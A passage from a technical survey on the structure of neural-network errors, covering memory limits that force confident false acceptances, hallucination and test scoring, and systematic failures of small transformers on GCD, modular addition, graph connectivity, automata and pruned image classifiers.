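The divergence measures how unlikely the true claims' scores would be if they were random draws from the false claims' scores. In the example above, true claims always get a "yes" and false claims get one a quarter of the time, so the divergence is log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 bits. The theorem holds in the limit as the number of facts grows and the share of claims that are true approaches zero. In that limit, no method can use less memory than the theorem's minimum, and some methods come arbitrarily close to it.

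### One score for every fact and some false claims

Which scores are best depends on the loss. Guo and Li used log-loss, the standard choice for probabilities, which charges −ln x for a true claim with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a false one. A score of 0.8 therefore costs 0.22 if the claim is true and 1.61 if it is false. They fixed the average loss on each group and looked for the two distributions with the smallest divergence. The argument has three steps:

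1. For any given scores on false claims, the cheapest scores for true claims come from reweighting them. Each score x gets a weight in proportion to x^λ, where λ is a positive number that depends on the permitted losses. A score of 0 gets no weight, so no true claim receives it.
2. Giving a false claim a high score adds to the loss but saves memory, because the claim then needs no separating from the facts. The combined cost is the curve −x^λ/C − κ ln(1 − x), where C and κ are positive constants. Guo and Li show that λ is greater than 1 and that the curve then has exactly two lowest points, 0 and a high score x*. False claims should receive only these two scores.
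3. True claims can use the same scores except for 0, so they all receive x*.

At the optimum, every fact gets the score x*. A fraction q* of false claims gets the same score, and the rest get 0. The divergence is log₂(1/q*), so with m bits of memory per fact, q* = 2^(−m). This is the only optimum whenever a network that stores nothing cannot meet the permitted losses.

The best shared score, x*, depends on how much weight training gives to true and false claims. If their total weights are equal, x* minimises −ln x − q* ln(1 − x), which gives x* = 1/(1 + q*).

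| Memory per fact | False claims with the same score as the facts | Shared score x* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 50% | 0.67 |
| 2 bits | 25% | 0.80 |
| 5 bits | 3.1% | 0.97 |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.999 |

With more memory, these errors are rarer but have more confident scores. The scores are still calibrated if half of the questions concern true claims, so 80% of the claims with a score of 0.80 are true.

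No confidence threshold can separate the facts from the false claims that receive the same score. With two bits per fact, a threshold below 0.80 accepts every fact along with a quarter of the false claims, and a threshold above 0.80 rejects everything. Giving those false claims a lower score, such as 0.6, would let a threshold remove them, but storing that difference takes memory the network doesn't have.

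Training can aim for caution instead. For yes-or-no decisions that accept a share a of true claims and a share b of false ones, Guo and Li show that the minimum memory per fact is

a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

With two bits of memory per fact, the best network that accepts every fact also accepts 25% of false claims. A network that accepts 90% of the facts can lower this to about 15%, and one that accepts half of them can lower it to 1.6%. Randomly rejecting half of the log-loss network's high-scoring claims would only lower it to 12.5%. The loss therefore affects the form of the errors here, as it did in the networks that computed 100 functions on 50 neurons. But when the set of possible claims is unlimited, no finite memory can eliminate false acceptances unless the network rejects every fact.

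### Tests on small networks and a fine-tuned language model

Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers from scratch to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. Every training step used all the true strings and an equal number of new false ones. Most false strings ended up with scores near 0, but some scored as high as the true strings. The scores formed a spread rather than two sharp points, especially when training put more weight on false strings.

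The networks in the reported comparison used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the losses they reached. One network, for example, used 1.81 bits per fact where 1.61 would have been enough. The excess rose to 20% when true strings had four times the weight of false ones. Even an ideal network with 1.61 bits per fact would give about a third of all false strings the same score as the true ones.

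In a second test, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, by freezing its weights and training small low-rank additions. The model had to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit IDs or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs it had to reject had realistic opening digits and correct check digits. Across 12 runs, the model used 14% to 22% more information than the minimum. The excess was about the same for ISBNs as for random IDs. Pretraining made learning faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off.

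Guo and Li put the measured losses into the formula, so these tests check the form of the errors and how efficiently the networks used their memory, but not whether a network's size predicts its error rate. The number of parameters can be a poor guide to memory. The networks trained from scratch stored about two bits per parameter, but the additions to Qwen stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter. In one ISBN run, this came to 3.44 bits per fact, and even an ideal network with that much memory would accept about 9% of false ISBNs.

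### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the true claims are a random selection, so no feature distinguishes false claims from true ones. Real falsehoods often do have such features. For example, a network can reject ISBNs with a wrong check digit with a rule that takes little memory, however many such numbers there are. The analysis also treats all false claims alike. A real network might be more likely to accept false strings that resemble a true one, which would give its errors a pattern. Guo and Li measured how many false strings scored highly, but not which ones.

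The assumption that true claims are rare seems to matter less. When Guo and Li raised the share of true claims from 0.3% to 30%, the excess over the minimum grew from 12% to 40% with equal weights, but the scores had much the same shape. Many real questions, however, have few possible answers. A birthday can fall on only 366 dates, so storing birthdays exactly takes far less memory per fact than storing 13-digit IDs.

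A bigger difference from practice is that the training data included false claims labelled as false. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, which contains few such labels and doesn't directly teach a model to reject the vast number of false claims that nobody has written down. The memory limit still applies to such a model, but it may make more errors than the optimum, and different kinds of errors.

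The theorem also assumes that the network makes the best possible use of the memory left for these facts after storing grammar and other regularities. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles. For people who appeared only four times in training, a model with about 253 million parameters got about 40% of the facts right. A model with 7.2 million parameters wrote fluent sentences but got almost all of the facts wrong. The theory predicts this kind of error, but the experiment doesn't test the formula.

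### Errors from missing facts and from scoring

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains hallucinations without assuming any shortage of memory. The explanation is partly statistical and partly about incentives.

The statistical part concerns facts that are rare or absent in the training data. If no rule determines a person's birthday and the date is not in the data, a model cannot tell which date is right. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often it is right, must give some probability to claims it has never seen, and some of those are false. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) uses the Good–Turing estimate, a standard way to judge how much a sample has missed. The estimated chance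 that the next item will be new is the share of items that occur exactly once in the sample. If 200 of 1,000 items occur once, about a fifth of further draws should be new. This estimate does not depend on the size of the network.

The other part is about tests, most of which give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so its expected score is higher than that of "I don't know". If tests deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues repeat this argument in the 2026 paper in *Nature* and conclude that accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing.

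OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 work, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. Guo and Li's theorem is compatible with this, but in their setting confident errors remain even though the network sees every fact in training and the loss penalizes such errors. A network could easily learn to decline all questions about ISBNs, but declining only the ones it has not stored is harder because telling those apart from the stored ones takes memory.

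The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Better scoring would reduce guessing, and more complete data would supply missing facts, but neither would add memory, as a larger network or an external database would. Researchers could separate the causes by showing a network every fact many times and penalising its wrong answers, as Guo and Li did. A language model in ordinary use probably has both problems.

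Repeating a question may help distinguish guessing from the kind of error in Guo and Li's optimum. Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* reports that researchers asked a chatbot for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. That looks like guessing among many dates with similar probabilities. In Guo and Li's optimum, a false claim with a high score gets the same score every time.

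### When rules and facts share the memory

Most real tasks mix arbitrary facts with rules. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, extended the theory to this case. They divide the information that a network keeps about its training data into three parts: the rules, the facts that no rule yields, and a record of which examples happened to be in the training set. If the network recognises all n arbitrary facts, the share of false claims it accepts is at least

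2^(−(C − R − E)/n),

where C is the total memory in bits, R is the memory used for rules and E is the memory used for the record of training examples. With 30,000 bits and 10,000 facts, the minimum is 12.5% if the facts have all the memory to themselves. If the rules take up 10,000 bits, it doubles to 25%.

Xu and colleagues also trained small transformers on invented family-like relations. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a rule implies that Carol is Alice's grandmother. They kept the numbers of arbitrary and derived facts in training fixed and varied the number of rules from 16 to 6,400. The threshold was always low enough to accept every true fact. Networks of the same size accepted more false claims when there were more rules, and larger networks were less affected. This agrees with the theory, though the researchers did not measure how much memory each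 part used.

A rule takes memory to store, but it can replace thousands of stored facts. Guo and Li argue that training therefore favours structure, because common patterns reduce the loss more than rare facts do. If so, a network that runs short of memory should lose arbitrary facts before rules. An observer could then predict which kinds of question it is likely to get wrong, even without being able to predict its wrong answers.

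### Which errors an observer could predict

If a network works at Guo and Li's optimum with m bits per fact, an observer can predict that it will err by accepting false claims rather than rejecting true ones, and that it will accept a fraction 2^(−m) of the false claims. The observer cannot predict which ones. In the thought experiment, that depends on which random table comes first, and a new series of tables would let through a different quarter of the false claims. The errors therefore count as scattered, although their direction is predictable. Like the list machine's errors, they recur whenever the same network runs. Guo and Li used the same seed throughout, so they did not test whether a retrained network accepts different false claims.

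Existing language models give some indirect evidence. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models on 1,311 questions about facts, from well known to obscure, that cannot be worked out by reasoning. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Newer models did not score significantly higher than older ones of the same size, which is what one would expect if facts are hard to compress. The models differ in their training data and in how often they decline to answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of parameter count.

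Which facts a model gets wrong is partly predictable. In a subset of 78 questions, the share of models that answered correctly rose with the number of views of the relevant Wikipedia page (a correlation of 0.77). Errors also varied by type of question, with wrong answers making up 37% to 47% of responses about founding years but less than 1% of those about capital cities. Li suggests this is because almost any four-digit number looks plausible as a year.

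The wrong answers were much less predictable. Li took 400 questions about obscure facts and checked how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Versions of a model that shared weights did so 30% to 55% of the time. For pairs of models from different companies, the median was zero and the average was 2%. The models in the Colombian law test had agreed far more often, but they were choosing from a short list of options. A few pairs from different companies shared many wrong answers, possibly because one model had learned from text the other had produced.

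## Experiments with small transformers trained on exact tasks

An arithmetic task, unlike a list of random serial numbers, has one short rule that gives every answer. A network that fails to learn that rule may still learn a simpler one that works for many inputs. The clearest example is computing the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. The GCD of 30 and 45 is 15.

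### Three rules that predict the wrong answers

Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained four-layer transformers of width 512 to output the GCD of two numbers up to a million, given as strings of digits. Charton repeated the experiment in 20 number bases. Training used new random pairs throughout, out of a trillion possible ones, so memorising pairs would not have helped.

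After training in base 10, a network got 84.7% of random pairs right. Charton also tested it on about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100. Here it got only 13 of the 100 GCDs right, namely 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. Three rules describe nearly all of its answers:

- Pairs with the same GCD get the same answer (99.9% of the time).
- The GCDs it gets right are all products of primes that divide the base, which are 2 and 5 in base 10.
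- For any other GCD, it gives the largest number on its list of correct GCDs that divides the true one.

The network answers 5 when the right answer is 15, 1 when it is 7, and 20 when it is 60. The rules therefore predict which pairs the network will get wrong and what it will answer.

The base in which the numbers are written explains which GCDs the network gets right. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, and the last two digits show whether it is divisible by 4 or 25. Testing divisibility by 3 or 7 requires every digit. In base 31, which is prime, the network got only the GCDs 1 and 31 right.

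The rules also explain how a network that can predict only a few different GCDs scores so well. The chance that two random integers have GCD k is 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for a GCD of 1 but only 0.27% for a GCD of 15. Adding these chances over all products of the base's primes gives the accuracy the rules imply.

| Base | GCDs right, out of 100 | Accuracy implied by the rules | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
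| 2 | 7 | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| 10 | 13 | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| 15 | 9 | 71.2% | 71.7% |
| 30 | 27 | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| 31 | 2 | 60.9% | 61.3% |

A formula in Charton's appendix gives 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15. These values fit the measurements less well than the direct sum does. In base 30, a network that is right on almost 95% of random pairs gets 73 of the first 100 GCDs wrong.

### The same errors at 300,000 and 714 million parameters

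Charton varied the size of the networks to test whether these errors arose because they were too small for the full method, and accuracy barely changed. In base 30, a network with one layer, a width of 32 and fewer than 300,000 parameters got 93.3% of random pairs right, while one with 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 714 million parameters got 93.4%. In base 31, every size scored about 61%. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time, also got only two GCDs right in base 31.

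Changing the training data made a much bigger difference. Charton made small numbers more common, so that the training pairs contained as many one-digit numbers as six-digit ones. In base 10, the number of correct GCDs rose from 13 to 48. Making large GCDs more common as well raised it to 65.

Longer training helped in some bases. One network in base 1000 had learned 13 GCDs after 84 rounds of 300,000 pairs, and then its loss stayed flat for about 100 rounds. Between rounds 188 and 193, its accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 jumped from 0.2% to 93%. It then learned multiples of 3, and by round 220 it predicted 22 GCDs correctly.

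The list of correct GCDs grew in these experiments, but the other two rules still held except during brief transitions. The best network trained with more small numbers used base 2401 and missed only 27 GCDs. It answered 1 when the GCD was any of the 16 primes from 29 to 97, 7 when it was 49, and 14 when it was 98.

So the errors are systematic, but a shortage of parameters doesn't explain them, at least in networks with more than 300,000. Charton's experiments don't show what a much smaller network would do, or that the largest one could compute every GCD exactly.

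The rules depend on the training data. When Charton made all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common in training, a base-10 network still sorted pairs into the same groups as before. The original network had answered 1 for every pair in the group with GCDs 1, 3, 7, 9, 11, 13 and so on. The new network's answer for this group kept changing during training. It was 1 at round 266, 73 at round 268, 7 at round 269 and 13 at round 270. Because 61% of random pairs have GCD 1, accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% in a single round, although the number of correct GCDs hardly changed.

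In ordinary training data, the smallest GCD in a group is also the most common, so it is the best single guess for the group. With balanced data, every GCD in the group is an equally good guess, and the one the model gives depends on chance, much as the random seed determines which of several tied modes a narrow linear network learns. It is still possible to predict which pairs will get the same answer, but not which answer they will get.

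In base 1000, the network trained on balanced data eventually stopped grouping pairs consistently. At round 400, it gave 18 different answers to pairs with GCD 1, none of them more than 13% of the time. This seems to have been a stage in learning, since by round 740 it got 95 of the 100 GCDs right. It did worst on the smallest GCDs, with only 43% of pairs correct for GCD 1.

### The right arithmetic, repeated the wrong number of times

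Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, found equally regular errors in networks trained on a harder task, a calculation with two loops. The calculation starts with an odd number n. The first loop replaces n with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and the second halves that result until it is odd. For n = 7, the first loop runs three times, giving 11, 17 and 26, and the second runs once, giving the answer, 13.

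Researchers trained 56 networks of the same design, one for each number base from 2 to 57. The network for base 24 got 99.7% of inputs right, and the one for base 3 got 25%. Nearly all of the variation in accuracy came from how many classes of inputs a network had learned. Each network was over 95% accurate on some classes and below 1% on the others.

The last binary digits of the input define the classes, because those digits determine how often each loop runs. The base-11 network, for example, had learned to handle inputs whose binary form ends in 001 or 1011. Three in eight odd numbers have one of these endings, which explains its 37% accuracy. In over 90% of failures, a network did the arithmetic correctly but ran the loops the wrong number of times, usually the highest number it had learned so far.

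Charton and Narayanan also compared the errors of the networks for bases 15 and 17 on the same 100,000 inputs. Each network was about 81% accurate. Both were wrong on 16,955 of the inputs, whereas independent errors would have coincided on about 3,200. This is a stricter test than changing the seed, because the two networks received each number as a different string of digits. Unlike the list machine's errors, these errors recur in a separately trained network.

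The networks had the same number of layers and the same width, so size does not explain why some bases did much better than others. Charton and Narayanan think even bases make the binary endings easier to learn, because the last digit of a number in an even base shows its last binary digit.

### Connected nodes, and two ways to run out of depth

Nobody has shown that the networks were too small for GCDs or loops. For graph connectivity, however, Ye and colleagues proved the limit of 3^L steps for a simplified transformer with L layers.

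The exact method represents a graph as a table A, with a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 1 for each node paired with itself, and then multiplies copies of the table. Each entry of A × A counts the ways to get from one node to another in two moves, where standing still counts as a move, so the entry is above zero exactly when the nodes are at most two steps apart. Each layer of the simplified transformer multiplies three copies of its current table. The first layer turns A into A³, which covers nodes up to three steps apart, and the second turns A³ into A⁹, which covers nodes up to nine steps apart.

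The same layers can also compute a much cruder heuristic, which adds up each node's links, ignoring where they go, and scores a pair of nodes by multiplying their totals. This works on many random graphs because nodes with many links usually belong to the same large cluster. Ye and colleagues proved that if a layer with non-negative weights treats all nodes alike, whatever their labels, its weights split into exactly two parts, one for the table method and one for the heuristic. Trained networks came close to this form.

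Training then determines how strong each part becomes. Early on, both parts grow, since both give high scores to pairs that are close together. After that, two kinds of graphs pull the heuristic in opposite directions:

- Disconnected graphs weaken it, because it wrongly joins well-linked nodes in separate pieces.
- Connected graphs that are too long for the network strengthen it. The table method gives distant pairs a score of zero, so only the heuristic can raise their scores.

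If too many training graphs are beyond the network's reach, the heuristic survives.

The two parts make different errors. A two-layer network that used only the table method on a chain of 12 nodes would miss the three pairs that are ten or eleven steps apart and get the other 63 right. All its errors would be missed connections, because the method never joins nodes that are not connected. Measurements came close to this pattern. Simplified transformers with two layers were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to nine steps apart, and those with three layers were as accurate on pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances.

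Now suppose a network uses only the heuristic on two separate chains of ten nodes. All 16 inner nodes have two links, so all 120 pairs of inner nodes get the same score and therefore the same answer. If that answer is "not connected", the network is wrong about the 56 pairs within the same chain, including some direct neighbours, and if it is "connected", the network is wrong about the 64 pairs in different chains. An observer could predict the errors in both cases, but only after finding out which method the network had learned.

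The standard transformers that did well on random graphs but failed on two chains seem to have relied heavily on the heuristic. They also failed on two cliques, groups in which every node links to every other. Adding layers without changing the training data did not fix the problem.

Restricting the training graphs to nine steps fixed the problem for both chains and cliques. In a further test with one-layer networks, which can reach three steps, training on graphs of up to three steps worked best overall. With a cut-off of two steps, the networks handled the shorter test chains but not the longer ones, and with a cut-off of four they struggled on both. When training included a few graphs beyond the limit, the networks still got the chains right as long as the table method accounted for roughly 90% of the sum of the squared weights.

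It is less clear what happens when the graphs keep growing. In *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) trained transformers on small problems and then moved them to larger ones. They counted a task as captured if the network stayed accurate with only a little extra training, proportional to the logarithm of the growth in problem size. The transformers captured sorting, but even very deep ones did not capture finding the shortest path between two nodes. The paper's theory does not rule out capturing shortest paths, so it doesn't explain this failure.

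### Modular addition with too few waves

Modular addition is addition on a clock face with p hours. With p = 12, 8 + 7 gives 3. Many trained networks solve it with waves, and the formula for these waves predicts where a network with too few waves should make errors.

A network can place each number from 0 to p − 1 on a circle, so that counting from 0 to p goes round the circle k times. The number k is the frequency of the wave. To add a and b, the network adds their angles and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer c. With one frequency, the score of c is

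cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The right answer scores 1, and an answer that is off by d scores cos(2πkd/p). The highest-scoring wrong answers are those for which kd is one more or one less than a multiple of p. If p is prime, these answers are off by plus or minus the inverse of k, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k modulo p.

For p = 113 and k = 1, the runners-up are the right answer plus or minus 1. For k = 5, they are the right answer plus or minus 45, because 5 × 45 = 225, which is one less than 2 × 113. In both cases the margin between the best score and the runner-up's is 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015.

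A network with several frequencies adds up their scores. A wrong answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another, so the correct answer's margin grows.

| Frequencies used (p = 113) | Distance of the runners-up from the right answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0015 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.0015 |
| 1 and 5 | 1 | 0.040 |
| 1 and 15 | 7 and 8 | 0.17 |

A network with one frequency makes no errors if it computes exactly. It fails when something disturbs the scores by more than the margin, as low precision can. If the network rounds its scores to the nearest 1/256, the right answer and both runners-up all get a score of 1, while every other answer gets less. With k = 5, any wrong answer should therefore be off by 45.

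McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, calculated how many frequencies give a comfortable margin. If a network picks m frequencies at random, its margin is above δm with probability at least ρ as long as

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 113, six frequencies give a margin above 0.6 with a probability of at least 90%. The number of frequencies required grows only logarithmically with p. The number that trained networks used grew at about the same rate, at least in networks with several layers or a trained embedding table. Solutions with one frequency were rare and appeared only at extreme training settings.

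### The same shortage in two kinds of network

Networks do not all combine the two inputs in the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two main methods in networks trained with p = 59. The Clock method adds the angles, as described above. The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two inputs on the circle. If the inputs lie nearly opposite each other, this point is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by

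|cos(πk(a − b)/p)|,

so the margin depends on the difference between the inputs. One Pizza network used the frequency 17, among others. By the formula, this wave is weakest when the inputs differ by 26 or 33, where it shrinks to less than 3% of its full strength.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing circles from trained networks. The Pizza network got 91.4% of sums right with three circles and 32.8% with one. With one circle, its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs. The Clock network got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference. Having too few circles can therefore cause systematic errors, but the method determines which inputs fail. Small changes in the starting weights or training settings can change which method a network learns, so a retrained copy might fail on different sums.

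These networks had learned the task at full size before the researchers cut them down, so the experiment cannot show how a network that is narrow from the start might adapt to its size.

### How narrow a network can be

Varying the width would test this more directly. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) built networks for p = 97 without training, by setting the weights of ReLU neurons to waves with random shifts. In the most accurate design, the input weights followed a square wave, which switches between two values, and the output weights followed a smooth wave. The results are averages over 40 seeds.

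| Hidden neurons | Sums right |
|---|---|
| 16 | 7.4% |
| 64 | 44.5% |
| 128 | 79.7% |
| 256 | 98.5% |
| 512 | 100.0% |

Each neuron adds some random error to the scores, and the errors partly cancel when there are many neurons. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) makes the same point about a similar design, where extra width adds more copies of the same frequencies with different shifts, but no new frequencies.

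These networks should make quite different errors from a network with one frequency. For p = 97, there are 48 distinct frequencies. If a network uses all of them equally, their scores add up to 48 for the right answer and −1/2 for every wrong answer. Since all wrong answers score the same, the random shifts should determine which one the network picks when it errs. Such errors would be scattered and would change with the seed. Swaroop's networks, which had 256 neurons, did use the 48 frequencies about equally.

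No published experiment seems to have tested these predictions by training networks of different widths and recording their wrong answers. Swaroop compared widths but recorded only accuracy. A useful test would measure how far each wrong answer is from the right one and check whether these distances match the inverses of the network's frequencies.

Three ReLU neurons are enough to compute a + b modulo p exactly, so low accuracy at 64 or 128 neurons does not mean that the task needs more. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) gives a much wider exact solution based on waves, with at most 4p neurons for odd p, or 388 for p = 97. The three-neuron solution does not use waves. The first neuron receives a + b, the second a + b − p + 1 and the third a + b − p. The second neuron's output minus the third's is 0 when a + b is less than p and 1 otherwise. Subtracting p times this difference from the first neuron's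 output gives the right answer, s. The network can then give each candidate c the score 2cs − c², which is highest when c = s.

On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 sets the three neurons to 15, 4 and 3, so s = 15 − 12 × (4 − 3) = 3. The candidate 3 scores 9, while 2 and 4 both score 8.

This solution needs less width but more precision. With p = 97, the top score can reach 9,216 while the runner-up is only 1 lower. If the network stored its scores too coarsely, its wrong answers would be next to the right one. The wave networks with 128 neurons fail because of their method, and the minimum width for an exact solution is far lower.

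*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs a width of at least order m/p to add m numbers modulo p exactly. If m zeros are changed to ones, one at a time, the right answer runs through all p values about m/p times. Each ReLU neuron can add only one bend to the network's scores along the way, so more cycles require more neurons. With a sine function in place of ReLU, two neurons are enough. The bound is too weak to be useful for sums of only two numbers.

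### Shortcuts that work for the usual counts

Some tasks that seem to need many sequential steps have a shallow solution. An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time, and its next state depends only on its current state and the new symbol. For example, a light switch is an automaton if a 1 flips it and a 0 leaves it alone. Starting from off, it ends up on if the number of ones is odd. A transformer would need 100 layers to follow an automaton step by step through 100 symbols.

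Liu, Ash and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that far fewer layers are always enough. A network can combine neighbouring steps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 100 symbols. For many automata, a fixed number of layers works at any length. One layer is enough for the light switch, because it can count the ones and then check whether the count is odd.

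Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind, though results varied a lot between runs. More complex automata needed deeper networks.

The light-switch networks failed when the share of ones changed. In training, zeros and ones were equally likely, so a full sequence usually had between 35 and 65 ones. Only about one sequence in two billion has 80 or more, and training used at most a million sequences. Accuracy fell on counts that were rare in training and on longer sequences. This fits a network that counts the ones correctly but has learned which counts are odd and which are even only for the usual counts. A recurrent network, which updates its state after each symbol, kept perfect accuracy on both tests.

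The errors therefore occur on sequences with unusual counts. The network again had enough layers for an exact solution, but it could fit the training data without learning one. Liu and colleagues got transformers to work on longer sequences by training them to write down each state and to attend mostly to recent symbols.

### What carries over to language models

In each of these experiments, one rule gives all the right answers and the researchers know how they sampled the training data, so it is fairly easy to recognise a simpler rule behind the errors. A language model learns a huge number of tasks from text that outsiders usually can't inspect. Its errors may look scattered only because nobody has found the rule behind them.

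The effect of size may also differ by task. Charton notes that in language processing, unlike in the GCD experiments, very small transformers cannot learn and accuracy improves with size. A network that must store facts and many rules in the same weights can run out of capacity in ways that a network with a single task does not.

Results are more mixed on a search task that is closer to how language models reason. In the game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 10 from 2, 3 and 5. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, trained 54 transformers with three to 48 layers to write out a search for the solution, including dead ends. Doubling the width of 12-layer networks raised their main parameters from 85 million to 340 million, but the best accuracy on one test set went from 53.15% to 52.95%. Going from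 12 layers to 24 or 48 changed the best accuracy there by less than a percentage point. Network size may not explain this plateau at all, because the networks could output at most 512 symbols, and the searches they learned from solved only 46% to 49% of the test problems within that limit.

Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which problems a network would fail. They described a reference search for each problem using twelve features, such as its depth and how often it backtracked. Given one problem that the network solved and one that it failed, a classifier using these features ranked them correctly 93% of the time. But the length of the search alone predicted success almost as well. The features only identify problems that are hard for the network, whereas Charton's much stronger rules predict the exact wrong answer.

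The biggest difference is that language models can write down intermediate steps. The depth limits of Ye and colleagues apply to a single pass through the network, but a model that writes out its work makes a new pass for every word. Zhang and colleagues gave eight open language models tasks with tool calls nested eight levels deep. The models' accuracy was between 1% and 15% when they had to handle all the levels at once, and between 43% and 99% when the researchers split the task so that each call to the model covered one level.

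## Experiments that prune trained networks or lower their rank

Engineers often get a small network by training a large one and then removing part of it. The errors of such a network need a different interpretation from those of a network that was small from the start, which can adapt to its size during training. The pruned network learned a solution that relied on the weights it then lost.

The three-neuron network for modular addition correctly adds all 144 pairs of numbers on a 12-hour clock. Removing any one neuron leaves two, but the errors depend on which neuron was removed.

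| Neuron removed | Sums right, out of 144 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 0 for every pair |
| Second | 78 | 11 whenever a + b is 12 or more |
| Third | 89 | 0 whenever a + b is 13 or more |

Each damaged network makes systematic errors, but someone who knew only that two neurons were left could not tell which rule the errors follow. Retraining after the damage lets the remaining weights adapt, which makes the experiment more like training a small network. Many studies of language models skip retraining because it takes too much compute.

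### Which images a pruned network gets wrong

In the best-known study of individual errors after pruning, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They pruned gradually during training, setting the smallest weights to zero until 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% had been removed. For each setting they trained 30 networks from new random starting weights, so they compared groups of networks rather than one network before and after pruning.

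At 90% pruning, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 72.6%. To find out whether the loss was even across classes, Hooker and colleagues took each network's accuracy on a class and subtracted its overall accuracy. For each class, they then compared the 30 differences for the pruned networks with the 30 for the unpruned ones, using Welch's t-test with a 5% threshold. By this test, 637 of the 1,000 classes had changed relative to the average. Some had gained, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

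They also looked for individual images where the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the 30 full ones, and called each a "pruning identified exemplar". At 90% pruning there were 5,136 of these, about a tenth of the test images. The definition doesn't depend on the right answer, so the change can be a correction as well as a new error. A full network got only 39.8% of these images right, compared with 81.2% of the others.

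To find out what these images had in common, 85 volunteers labelled 1,230 images without knowing which ones were affected.

| Feature of the image | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a fine distinction, such as rock crab or fiddler crab | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| Shows several objects | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Has a wrong or inadequate label | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Is abstract, such as a cartoon or sculpture | 5.8% | 3.4% |
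| Is blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Many of the "errors" are therefore debatable. A network that changes its label from "canoe" to "paddle" has not obviously got worse if the photograph shows both.

The first row gives an observer a weak but usable rule. If the percentages hold for all the test images at 90% pruning, pruning affects about 36% of the images that need a fine distinction and about 7% of the rest.

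The pattern was clearer when Hooker and colleagues deliberately corrupted the images. They found that 90% pruning lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 64.1% on brightened photographs, and from 42.2% to 25.3% on photographs with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels.

### How many of the changes are noise

In the same study, Hooker and colleagues converted the weights of trained networks from 32 bits to 16, which changed accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

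| Change to the network | Accuracy | Classes marked as changed | Images marked as affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

A thousand tests with a 5% threshold should mark about 50 classes by chance even if nothing has changed, which is close to the 58 marked for 16-bit weights.

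The 2,019 images are more surprising, since such fine rounding rarely changes an answer. Most of these changes probably come from different random seeds, if Hooker and colleagues trained a separate group of networks here, as they describe doing for each compression method. When 30 networks split almost evenly between two labels, another 30 can easily produce the opposite majority.

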